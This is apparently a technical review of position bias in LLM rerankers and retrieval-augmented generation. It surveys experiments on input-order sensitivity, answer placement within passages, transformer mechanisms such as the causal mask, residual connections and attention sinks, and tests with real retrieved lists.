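Frohmann and colleagues report the share of passage pairs that reordering the input reverses, calculated as (1 − τ)/2 and averaged over ten random orders. For eleven general-purpose models with no training for ranking, this share ranged from 24% for Granite-8B to 39% for Qwen3-1.7B. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B both reversed about 30% of pairs. These figures are higher than Bito's, but Frohmann's shuffles also changed which passages shared a prompt.

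Ranking quality for a single query also varied a lot with input order. Averaged over the eleven models and 18 collections, nDCG@10 was 0.42 across the ten orders and 0.29 when each query was scored on its worst order. The worst order differs from query to query, so no single way of sorting the candidates would produce all these losses at once.

A reranker usually passes its results to another component, so Frohmann and colleagues also measured how input order changes the set of passages passed on. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in five ways, all with almost the same ranking quality (nDCG@10 between 0.449 and 0.459), and kept every passage that scored above a fixed cutoff. When the same candidates appeared in two different orders, the resulting sets overlapped by an average of 66% for the least stable version and 84% for the most stable. Scoring the candidates again in the same order reproduced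 98.5% of the set, so noise explains little of the difference between orders.

They also reranked the ten passages for multi-hop questions and gave the top five to a separate model that wrote the answer. All ten fit in one prompt, so the reranker always compared each passage with the same nine others. Even so, the final answer differed between two orders 22% of the time with the untrained Qwen3-4B as the reranker, and 9% of the time with GPT-5.4.

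The GPT-5.4 figure depends partly on how the sorting code breaks ties, because the model gave both passages the same score in nearly half of the pairs. The figure is 9% with a tie-breaking rule that ignores input order, and 20% when tied passages stay in their input order. In passage reranking, keeping tied passages in their input order also raised nDCG@10 from 0.468 to 0.511, presumably because it preserved the retriever's ranking among them. A pipeline's sorting code, as well as its model, can therefore make its output depend on input order.

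### Early slots or late slots?

Bito and colleagues' evidence for a preference for late slots comes from one untrained model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the film dataset. They don't plot exposure for any other combination of model and dataset, so Mistral and Qwen may behave differently.

Qiao and colleagues found the opposite preference in three rerankers fine-tuned for search (RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5). They took twenty candidates for each query from MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions, and put the relevant passage in each of the twenty positions in turn. All three did worse when it came late in the list. ResRank, another fine-tuned model, fits this pattern, since it did best on average with the retriever's order and worst with the reverse.

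Training data probably explains part of the preference for early passages. Training lists usually come from a retriever, so relevant passages are more often near the top, and a model can learn to favour that position. Qiao and colleagues tested this by training the same base model with and without shuffled lists. When they shuffled the candidates at test time, average nDCG@10 on ten BEIR datasets fell from 50.2 to 40.3 (out of 100) for the model trained without shuffled lists, but only from 51.6 to 49.8 for the model trained with them.

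The reranker in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) was also trained on lists in the retriever's order, but reversing or shuffling its input caused no significant loss in ranking quality. It encodes each candidate independently, so a candidate's position in the list can't affect its encoding.

Untrained models don't always favour late slots, with fine-tuned ones favouring early slots. The untrained Qwen3-4B in the study by Frohmann and colleagues gave higher scores to passages in early slots. The effect shrank when they changed a placeholder grade in the answer template, so part of it came from the template. The effect also didn't carry over to the ranking. When they controlled the position directly, none of the 18 collections showed a consistent advantage for early slots in nDCG@10.

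In many prompts, each passage is labeled with its position number, so moving a passage also changes its label. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) shuffled only the labels. RankZephyr's average nDCG@10 over three test sets fell from 65.5 to 61.8, while ListT5's rose by 0.2.

RankZephyr's output may depend more on the passages' labels than on their positions. On DL20, the 2020 set of web queries, shuffling the labels lowered its score by 3.5 points, while shuffling the passages lowered it by 0.5 in tests by Qiao and colleagues. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the two tests. RankZephyr may also do worse with numbers out of sequence because it has always been given them in order.

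The same problem could affect the late-slot result, because Bito and colleagues took their rankings from label probabilities. If the labels followed the input order, a preference for certain labels would look the same as a preference for late slots. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias separately for each model and prompt format.

### Where the answer is inside a passage

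Moving a whole passage tests the effect of its position in the input. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answer's position within the passage also matters. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues built two sets of questions and left the passages unchanged, because inserting an answer at a chosen point can make a passage read unnaturally.

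Zeng and colleagues built SQuAD-PosQ from an existing dataset that marks where each answer begins in its passage. They sorted 92,749 questions into six groups by that position. The passages average only 117 words, and many models have probably seen them in training, so the researchers also built FineWeb-PosQ. They took 13,902 educational web passages of 500 to 1,024 words and had GPT-4o-mini write questions about a particular part of each one. After filtering, they had 25,775 questions about the beginning, middle or end of a passage.

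Their Position Sensitivity Index (PSI) compares a model's worst group with its best:

PSI = 1 − min(s) / max(s)

where s is the list of nDCG@10 scores, one for each group. If a model scores 90 for answers at the beginning, 80 in the middle and 72 at the end, its PSI is 1 − 72/90, or 0.2. Equal scores give a PSI of 0, however low they are.

The table gives nDCG@10 (out of 100) on FineWeb-PosQ for five of the models, and their PSI on both datasets. A late-interaction model, such as jina-colbert-v2, encodes the query and the passage separately, with many vectors for each, then compares the vectors. A full-interaction reranker processes the query and the passage together.

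| Model | Type | Beginning | Middle | End | PSI, FineWeb | PSI, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 89.4 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Embedding | 81.7 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 90.8 | 83.4 | 73.7 | 0.189 | 0.116 |
| jina-colbert-v2 | Late interaction | 91.7 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 0.499 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Full interaction | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

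All six full-interaction rerankers in the study had a PSI below 0.03 on both datasets. Embedding and late-interaction models lost 15.6% on average when the answer came later in the passage. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to attention between the query and the whole passage, which lets a reranker find the relevant part wherever it is. An embedding model compresses the passage into one vector before comparing it with the query.

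Larger embedding models reduced position bias but didn't eliminate it. On FineWeb-PosQ, PSI fell from 0.259 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to 0.189 for the 8B version, still more than ten times the value for the 8B reranker. One embedding model, NV-embed-v2, did worst when the answer came at the beginning, so the preference for early text isn't universal.

A small PSI doesn't necessarily mean position bias. BM25 ignores word order, so the location of the answer can't directly affect its score, yet its PSI on SQuAD-PosQ was 0.059. The groups contain different questions, and some groups are harder for BM25. These differences in difficulty make the rerankers' low values more convincing, and they can't explain a fall as large as jina-colbert-v2's. But two of the embedding models had a PSI of only 0.03 or 0.04 on SQuAD-PosQ, which is weak evidence of bias.

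These rerankers score each passage separately, so their results don't show whether a passage's position in the input list affects its ranking. A listwise reranker could find an answer anywhere in a passage and still rank that passage too low because it came late in the list. Full-interaction reranking also can't recover a passage that an embedding retriever misses because its answer comes near the end.

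## Why do transformers weight some positions more than others?

Researchers have traced position bias to the tasks on which models are trained and to the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Even before training, a transformer combines information from different positions unevenly. Training can then strengthen, reshape or partly override this pattern. Researchers still disagree about how much design and training each contribute.

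### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer uses attention to pass information between tokens. To update a token, the layer compares that token's "query" vector with a "key" vector for every token it may draw on. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1 and can be tiny but never exactly zero. The layer then uses these weights to average information from the tokens.

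Most language models have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector, so a passage can affect the answer only if information from it reaches that vector.

Suppose the input has four tokens and every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it may use. After one layer, token 1 still contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, token 3 is a third of each of the first three, and token 4 is a quarter of all four. In the second layer, token 4 averages these four mixtures. Token 1 is in all of them, so its share is

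¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48, or 52%.

| Token | Paths to token 4 in two layers | Share after one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 52% | 72% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Earlier tokens have more paths to the output, which explains the pattern. Information from token 1 can pass through token 1, 2, 3 or 4, while information from token 4 can only stay at token 4. The difference grows quickly with depth. In ten layers, a token 100 places back has about 4.3 trillion paths to the last token, although each path carries very little weight.

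For long inputs, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a formula for this pattern. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers, equal attention and no other connections between layers, the density of influence on the output is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The area under this curve gives the influence of any stretch of the input. For the first fraction c, it is

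c × [1 + ln(1/c) + … + (ln(1/c))^(H−1) / (H−1)!]

For the first tenth, c is 0.1 and ln(1/c) is 2.303. With two layers, the share is 0.1 × (1 + 2.303), or 33%. A third layer adds 2.303²/2 inside the brackets, which raises the share to about 60%.

| Layers | First tenth | Middle tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.4% | 0.02% |

With only a causal mask, a one-layer transformer has no position bias. Adding layers creates a strong bias toward early positions but none toward late ones, so the causal mask alone can't produce the U-shaped accuracy curves.

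Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that influence moves towards the first token whenever every permitted attention weight stays above some minimum ε. Equal attention is a special case of this. In their model, token j's share of the influence after t layers is at most a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t. As layers are added, this bound shrinks towards zero for every token except the first, regardless of the text. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it, because the first token can still influence the last one through several layers.

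### Residual connections and the last token

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Chowdhury models a layer with a residual connection as

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × average over permitted tokens

where α is the share that comes from attention. With α = ½ and two layers, the four tokens in the example have shares of 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The last token now has the most influence because a quarter of its original content, (1 − α)², skips attention in both layers.

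Tokens in the middle have fewer paths to the output than the first token. Unlike the last token, they also can't reach the last position through residual connections alone, because these keep information at the same position. Their information has to pass through at least one attention step, which averages it with information from other tokens.

Influence falls from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the last, so the curve is U-shaped only because of that final token. In the question-answering tests by Liu and colleagues, the question came after the passages, so the last token wasn't part of any passage. The jump therefore can't explain why models did better when the answer was in the 20th passage than in the 10th.

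Chowdhury tested the formula on a 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, by measuring how sensitive its output was to each of 2,048 input tokens. The measured and predicted curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. This correlation mainly confirms the long decline from the start, because a formula without the final spike would badly misplace only one token in the ranking. But the measured curve does show the spike, and untrained GPT-2 models also had a U-shaped curve.

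After training, the last token's advantage had spread over the final 10 to 15% of the input, roughly 200 to 300 tokens, which is enough to cover a passage. The ratio between the most and least influential positions also rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that training doesn't overcome the built-in bias. The spread is also evidence that training created much of the recency bias that could help a late passage, because in the untrained model only the last token had the advantage.

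Training also made the model sensitive to where documents begin. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained model's curve had sharp spikes at the joins, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. If rerankers behave the same way, text near the edge of a passage could have extra influence whichever slot the passage is in.

### Preference for nearby tokens

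Models also need to represent word order. Many use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. The score for two tokens then depends on both their content and the distance between them. Another method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the distance. A penalty of m per token multiplies the attention weight by e^(−m) for each step back.

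ALiBi favours recent tokens within a layer, but the causal mask gives earlier tokens more paths across layers. Wu and colleagues combine the two effects. For a token x places back, influence after t + 1 layers is roughly proportional to

(number of paths) × e^(−mx)

and is highest at about x = t/(e^m − 1). If attention halves with each step back, m is ln 2 and the peak is t places back, so doubling t moves the peak twice as far from the end. This produces one hump, not a U. Depending on the length of the input, the hump may be near the end, in the middle or beyond the first token, in which case influence simply rises towards the start.

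In Wu and colleagues' analysis, RoPE reduces attention to distant tokens less than an ALiBi-style penalty does. The analysis assumes that models rely mainly on the parts of the query and key vectors that rotate slowly. These turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so attention hardly falls over short distances. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on data where the correct answer was equally likely to be in any position, and the deeper networks favoured early items more. Both RoPE and the ALiBi-style penalty reduced this preference, but the penalty reduced it more.

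In an untrained model, RoPE makes almost no difference. Query and key vectors are random, so rotating them gives equally random vectors and attention stays nearly uniform. When Chowdhury removed RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 model, the curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original. He concludes that attempts to flatten RoPE's decay treat only a symptom. But his argument depends on queries and keys being random, and they no longer are in a trained model.

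### Why doesn't influence collapse onto the first token?

If the causal mask pushes influence towards the first token in every layer, a model with dozens of layers should respond to almost nothing else, but large models don't behave this way. Both 2026 papers on the subject say that Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem, and both solve it with residual connections. They disagree about whether the connections are enough on their own.

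In Chowdhury's model, α is the same in every layer, so the last token retains (1 − α)^H of its original content after H layers. With α = ½ and 24 layers, this is about 0.000006% of all influence, and nearly all the influence would be close to the start. On an input of 2,048 tokens, the last token would still have more than eighty times the influence of the token before it, so a plot on a logarithmic scale would show a clear U. With α = 0.05, the last token would keep 29%.

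Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the attention share λ differ between layers. They prove that the sum of these shares decides what happens as layers are added without limit, provided the model's weights stay within certain bounds:

- If λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + … is finite, later tokens keep some of their influence.
- If the sum is infinite, all influence moves to the first token.

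For example, shares of 1/t² in layer t have a finite sum, so there is no collapse, while shares of 1/t have an infinite sum and lead to slow collapse. Any constant share above zero also has an infinite sum, which is their objection to Chowdhury's solution.

The theorem doesn't settle the matter for real models, since any model with a finite number of layers has a finite sum. The size of that sum matters, so Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in trained models by comparing the size of each attention update with that of the vector it was added to. If an update is a tenth as long as the existing vector and points in the same direction, λ is 1/11, or about 9%.

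They used these shares to predict how much each of 256 input tokens influences the output in ten trained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three text collections. They compared the predicted and measured curves by Wasserstein distance, the average distance influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the input's length.

| Attention share in each layer | Mean distance from measured influence |
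|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connections) | 0.62 |
| ½ | 0.60 |
| Measured for each layer | 0.09 |

A distance of 0.62 is about 158 tokens, and 0.09 is about 23. A fixed share of one half was almost as inaccurate as having no residual connections. This is good evidence against one half, but Chowdhury fits α to the model, and the comparison doesn't test whether a smaller constant would work. At 2,048 tokens, the advantage of measured shares varied by model. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the distance was 0.14 with measured shares and 0.15 with one half. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 0.06 with measured shares and 0.74 with one half.

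Chowdhury objects that earlier work by Herasimchyk and colleagues takes its shares from trained models, so it can't separate the effects of design and training. The objection still applies in part to their newer work. For models with ALiBi, they removed all information about content and kept only the mask, the fixed distance penalty and the measured shares. The prediction for the ALiBi model Falcon-RW-7B was still within 0.05 on all three collections. But for models with RoPE, they averaged the trained model's attention over many texts, so the prediction includes learned preferences.

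They also tested whether the theory could predict the effect of changing a model. They made the attention updates in six models 20% weaker, which should move influence towards the end of the input, or 20% stronger, which should move it towards the start. The first and last 26 tokens gained or lost influence in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because altering one layer also affects attention in later layers.

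These mechanisms do not always produce a U-shaped pattern of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that meets their conditions on attention, but in which the middle token has 84% of the influence, the first 2% and the last 14%. The shape depends on how strongly the mask, the residual connections and the preference for nearby tokens affect a particular model.

### Bias from training demands

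*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains the U-shaped position bias as an adaptation to training. Some tasks need information from anywhere in the input, while others mostly need the most recent part. A model trained on both might learn to give more weight to the beginning and end of the input.

To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 nouns, so the models had no earlier experience of ordinary text. In one task, free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position was equally important. In the other, running span, it had to repeat the last n items, with n between 1 and 7. If each n is equally likely, the last item is needed in every trial and the seventh from last in only one in seven.

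After training on free recall alone, the models recalled nearly everything, so their accuracy curve was not U-shaped. They did show primacy, because they tended to start recalling from the beginning of the list. Training on running span alone produced recency. When trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama's accuracy remained almost perfect but it started recalling from both ends of the list.

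These tasks resemble psychology experiments more than language modelling, so Salvatore and colleagues also trained the models to complete a short run of symbols taken from a longer list. Performance was near its maximum when the runs came from anywhere in the list, and also when they came mostly from the end. When training combined both kinds of run, performance followed a U-shaped curve across list positions, again much more clearly in GPT-2 than in Llama.

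Architecture also matters in this account. Free recall places equal demand on every position in the list, so the task alone doesn't explain primacy. T5, whose encoder processes the list in both directions, learned the same task without favouring the beginning. A recurrent network, which processes items one at a time and updates a running memory, did favour the beginning. Recurrent networks have no causal mask, so counting paths through the mask can't explain their primacy. Left-to-right processing may cause primacy in more than one way.

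Wu and colleagues also found that the U-shaped accuracy curve depended on training data. Their networks read eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. With position encoding, accuracy was U-shaped when the matching item was either first or last in every training example. It was not U-shaped when the match was equally likely to be in any position, or when it was always first, always in the middle or always last. With the causal mask but no position encoding, the networks learned to favour the beginning but not the end, even when both were equally useful.

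### Attention sinks

In many models, some tokens, usually the first, receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Wu and colleagues attribute these "attention sinks" to the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Only the first token can pass information to every other token, directly or through others, so its influence grows with depth.

This explanation fits two observations by Gu and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite. When each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole input and didn't appear at the start of each window. When the mask let all tokens attend to a group of opening tokens, every token in that group became a sink. Replacing softmax with a function that can set weights to zero also weakened sinks, as this explanation would predict.

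Salvatore and colleagues tested whether attention sinks are useful by disrupting attention in layers where the first token received, on average, more than 80% of the attention from itself and later tokens. In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, most of all for the first item. In running span, accuracy didn't change significantly. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve, while Llama did worse only near the beginning.

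The difference between tasks suggests that sinks help a model retrieve information from the whole input and matter less for recent items. But the disruption affected entire attention layers, so it could have removed other useful functions along with the sink. Disrupting attention at other positions caused only local losses, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. A more precise test would change only the attention to the first token.

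### Which tests separate the explanations?

The explanations make different predictions about untrained models and about models with the same design but different training.

| Explanation | Untrained model | Trained with equal demand on all positions | Trained with extra demand at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask alone | Primacy | Primacy, stronger with depth | Primacy |
| Mask, residual connections and distance decay | Often a U in influence | Often a U in influence | Often a U, with more recency if attention shifts to recent tokens |
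| Training demands | No specific prediction | Primacy in left-to-right models | U-shaped recall |

Chowdhury's untrained models show that a U-shaped influence curve can arise without training. Salvatore and colleagues found that the same design can produce different recall curves after different training. Likewise, Qiao and colleagues' rerankers became much less sensitive to input order when the same base model was trained on shuffled lists.

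These findings are compatible if a model's design creates an initial position bias and training determines how much of that bias remains in its answers. Training seems to matter more for the differences that robustness tests measure, because it can change accuracy at a given position without changing the mask or residual connections. But the evidence on training comes mostly from small models and artificial lists. A stronger test would train larger models of the same design on ordinary text with important information in different places, then measure influence and accuracy at each position.

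Chowdhury followed Qwen2-0.5B through its first 100 training steps, and the middle of the curve never rose. But 100 steps are far too few to show what a full training run can do, and the training texts weren't chosen to make information in the middle more useful.

### Influence on the output and answer accuracy

The architectural theories predict influence, or how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. But Liu and colleagues measured the lost-in-the-middle effect as a difference in the share of correct answers. Chowdhury says that his measure doesn't directly capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two for future work.

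In the trained Qwen2 model, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential. If accuracy followed influence closely, the model would be almost unable to use the middle of its input. Yet moving the answer passage lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by at most 22 points in the twenty-passage test, and often lowers newer models' accuracy by only two or three. These are different models, but the difference in scale is too large for influence to convert into accuracy in any simple way.

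A trained model can also attend to a relevant passage in the middle, and a little information may be enough for a correct answer. In free recall, Llama repeated nearly every item but still tended to start at certain positions, which shows that high accuracy can hide a bias. Greater influence from a favoured position can also make an answer worse, because the model may rely on a distractor there instead of the passage with the answer.

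How researchers measure influence also matters. Chowdhury adds up the model's scores for all possible next tokens and measures how sensitive this sum is to each input token. But raising every score by the same amount leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the sum can change without affecting the prediction. This may not matter in an untrained model, where every score should in theory follow the same pattern across positions, but it makes the results for trained models harder to interpret. Herasimchyk and colleagues use the probability of the predicted token, which is closer to what determines an answer. As a check, they also blanked out one token at a time, and the two measures gave similar curves.

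A prompt often starts with instructions and ends with the question, so its first and last tokens may not belong to any passage. Even an accurate curve of position bias across tokens therefore doesn't translate directly into one across passage slots. The passage in slot 1 benefits from primacy only if that advantage extends beyond the instructions, and the last passage benefits from recency only if that advantage extends back past the question.

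## Does position still matter when a retriever fills the context?

Most tests of position bias in generators use constructed lists, in which distractors surround one passage containing the answer. A working retriever may return several passages with the answer, or none, and it orders its results by estimated relevance. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on both kinds of list. They found position bias in the constructed lists but concluded that it hardly affects accuracy in real ones, because the favoured positions increase the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones.

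### The distracting effect

This argument needs a measure of how misleading a passage is. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer. They instruct it to answer from the passage, or to abstain by writing "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that the model doesn't abstain:

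DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where q is the question and p the passage. If the model abstains with probability 0.9, the passage has a DE of 0.1.

A model might also answer from memory, which would raise the DE of every passage for that question. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question. Cuconasu and colleagues apply fixed cutoffs across questions, calling a passage a hard distractor if its DE is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. Memory could inflate their count of hard distractors, but it doesn't seem to account for most of it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of the questions in TriviaQA from memory and only 20% of those in PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Yet with the best retrieval pipeline, the top ten passages included a hard distractor for more PopQA questions (76%) than TriviaQA questions (45%).

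### Constructed lists

Cuconasu and colleagues drew 500 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google queries. They first moved a hard distractor through a list of weak ones and calculated the DE of the whole list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the DE was 36–44% with the hard distractor at the beginning or end and 28–34% with it in the middle. A hard distractor is defined as having a DE above 80% on its own, so the weak passages around it reduced its effect considerably in every position.

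They also tested lists with a relevant passage (one that contains the answer). In one example, the question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the passage in slot 2 supported the right answer, 2002. Qwen answered 1996 when a hard distractor about the Summer Games was in slot 5, but 2002 when the distractor was in slot 3.

The table gives Qwen's accuracy in percent on lists of five. All the other passages were weak distractors.

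| Slot of the hard distractor | Relevant passage in slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the list | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, more than moving the relevant passage to any other slot did. The distractor usually did more harm in slot 5 than in slot 3, by about 2.3 points when the relevant passage was in slot 1 or 2. When the relevant passage was in slot 4, the distractor did more harm in slot 3, by 0.8 points, but that difference is only 12 questions and may be due to chance.

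Qwen had the strongest position bias of the four models. The three Llama models were less sensitive to where the relevant passage appeared, although distractors generally affected them more at either end of the list too.

### Real retrieved lists

For the second test, Cuconasu and colleagues took 500 new questions from each set and retrieved passages from Wikipedia using either BM25 or the dense retriever BGE, with or without a reranker. They gave the model the top five or ten passages in five orders, including the ranked order, its reverse and a random order.

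They based the other two orders on the constructed lists. One puts the highest-ranked passages in the slots where a relevant passage had helped most. For Qwen with five passages, it fills slots 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2, starting with the top-ranked passage. The other puts the highest-ranked passages in the slots where a distractor had done the least harm. For Qwen, it fills slots 3, 2, 4, 1 and 5.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the top five passages. The "no passages" column is the average over the three question sets when the models answered from memory.

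| Model and retrieval | No passages | Ranked | Reversed | Random | Best slots for relevance | Least harmful slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BGE + reranker | 44.5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BGE + reranker | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BGE + reranker | 59.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, BGE + reranker | 72.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
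| Qwen2.5-7B, BM25 only | 44.5 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

With five passages, no order differed significantly from the random one for any model or retriever. With ten passages, Cuconasu and colleagues report one exception. Qwen with BGE and no reranker scored 71.00% with the order that favours relevance and 68.87% with the random order.

### Why the effects might cancel out

Hard distractors look relevant, so retrievers tend to rank them highly. Amiraz and colleagues found that, for every retrieval method they tested, higher-ranked irrelevant passages had a larger distracting effect on average. Adding a reranker increased this effect in the top positions, presumably because an irrelevant passage that two models rank highly is also more likely to mislead the generator. Cuconasu and colleagues found a hard distractor in the top ten passages for 51% of questions with BM25 and 66%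 with BGE and a reranker. BGE with the reranker also retrieved more relevant passages.

In an invented example, the top passage contains the answer for 60% of questions, is a hard distractor for 30% and has no effect for the rest. Moving it to a favoured slot raises accuracy by 4 points on the questions where it contains the answer and lowers it by 8 points on those where it is a hard distractor. The average change is

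0.6 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 0

even though the move affects accuracy on 90% of the questions.

The results for the two designed orders are consistent with this. For Qwen, the orders are nearly opposite, yet their scores differed by less than a point.

But Cuconasu and colleagues infer the cancellation from where relevant and distracting passages appear in the ranking. They don't test it directly, for example by removing the hard distractors from real lists and checking whether order then matters more. With BGE and a reranker, 47% of questions had no hard distractor in the top five, so for those questions there was little to cancel the benefit of a good position. Order may also matter less in real lists for simpler reasons. Rearranging a list with no relevant passage can't put the answer in a better position, and a list with several is likely to have one in a good position anyway.

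Some models also need the passages less. Llama-3.3-70B scored 72% from memory and about 75% with retrieval, so passage order could make little difference. Qwen gained the most from retrieval and had the largest gap between its best and worst orders, 3.2 points. Its gap in the constructed lists without a hard distractor was 3.7 points, so cancellation appears to have removed little of the effect for this model. Either gap may be partly due to chance.

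### How much can the test rule out?

Qwen scored 68.53% with the passages in ranked order and 71.33% with them in reverse, a difference of 42 questions out of 1,500. Cuconasu and colleagues compared each order only with the random one, so they don't report whether this difference is significant. Reversed order scored higher than ranked order in 13 of their 15 combinations of model, retriever and list length. The combinations share questions, so they aren't independent, but they suggest a small advantage for placing the top-ranked passage last, next to the question.

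The random order also beat the ranked order for Qwen by 2.47 points, which wasn't significant, while the exception with ten passages was significant at only 2.13 points. Both can be true because the researchers used a paired test, the Wilcoxon test, whose result depends on how many individual answers change. For answers that are either right or wrong, it reduces to approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

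where b is the number of questions that the model gets right only in one order, and c the number it gets right only in the other. A result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

A gap of 2.47 points means that b − c is 37. If the test pooled all 1,500 questions, this gap is non-significant only if b + c is at least 357, which is nearly a quarter of the questions. A non-significant difference in average accuracy would therefore imply that changing the order turned many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right.

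Cuconasu and colleagues call the accuracies "statistically equivalent". Their test can't establish that, because it missed a gap of 2.5 points when the effect in constructed lists was itself under four points. Their evidence still makes a large average effect unlikely for these models on short factual questions in English, with five or ten passages. They leave multi-hop questions and fact verification to future work.

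### Later tests

Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that position had a similarly small effect on multi-hop questions. With five passages from MuSiQue, 54.5% of answers were exactly correct when the relevant passages were at the beginning, 53.9% when they were in the middle and 55.7% when they were at the end. In a full pipeline, putting the most relevant passages last added between 0 and 0.3 points on three datasets, but that pipeline kept only two to four passages per question, so there was little to rearrange. The generator was Flan-T5-XL, an older model whose encoder reads the input in both directions, so the results may not apply to standard decoders.

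*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also provides evidence that position has a small effect in short prompts. It estimated how much each document contributed to the output. The first documents contributed most when the documents were ranked, but the average contribution was even across positions after they were shuffled. The prompt described the documents as ranked, which may have encouraged the models to rely on the first ones.

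Other results suggest a larger effect. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that putting the most relevant documents at the beginning or end improved accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, which Cuconasu and colleagues also tested. *Rank4Gen* (2026) found substantial differences between orderings of passages from a top-five list, even when all the passages were relevant, but it also varied which passages the generator received.

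Order can matter more when it carries meaning. The system in *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) retrieves facts as an ordered chain, and shuffling them lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 48.7%. Position bias may explain only part of this drop. List length may matter too. *BERAG* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL twenty documents with each question about an image and found that the model still did much better when the right document was among the first four.

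In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest contrast between average accuracy and individual answers. They kept the answer passage in a fixed slot of a five-passage list and rearranged the other four. They report that, on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, reordering led Llama-3-8B to a wrong answer in 50.8% of cases when the answer passage was in slot 1 and 85.5% when it was in slot 4.

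Average error rates this high wouldn't fit the accuracy in the other tests, so these figures seem to count a question as an error if the model got it wrong in any order. They may include questions the model got wrong in every order. But those questions would count as errors no matter which slot held the answer passage, so they can't explain the 35-point difference between slots.

Average accuracy changed much less when Zhang and colleagues shuffled whole lists. It fell by 0.3 to 5.7 points across seven modified versions of the model and three question sets. One version, trained to reduce position bias, lost less than a point on Natural Questions. In the error test, which used a different retriever, that version's error rate still ranged from 29.5% to 73.2% depending on the position of the answer passage.

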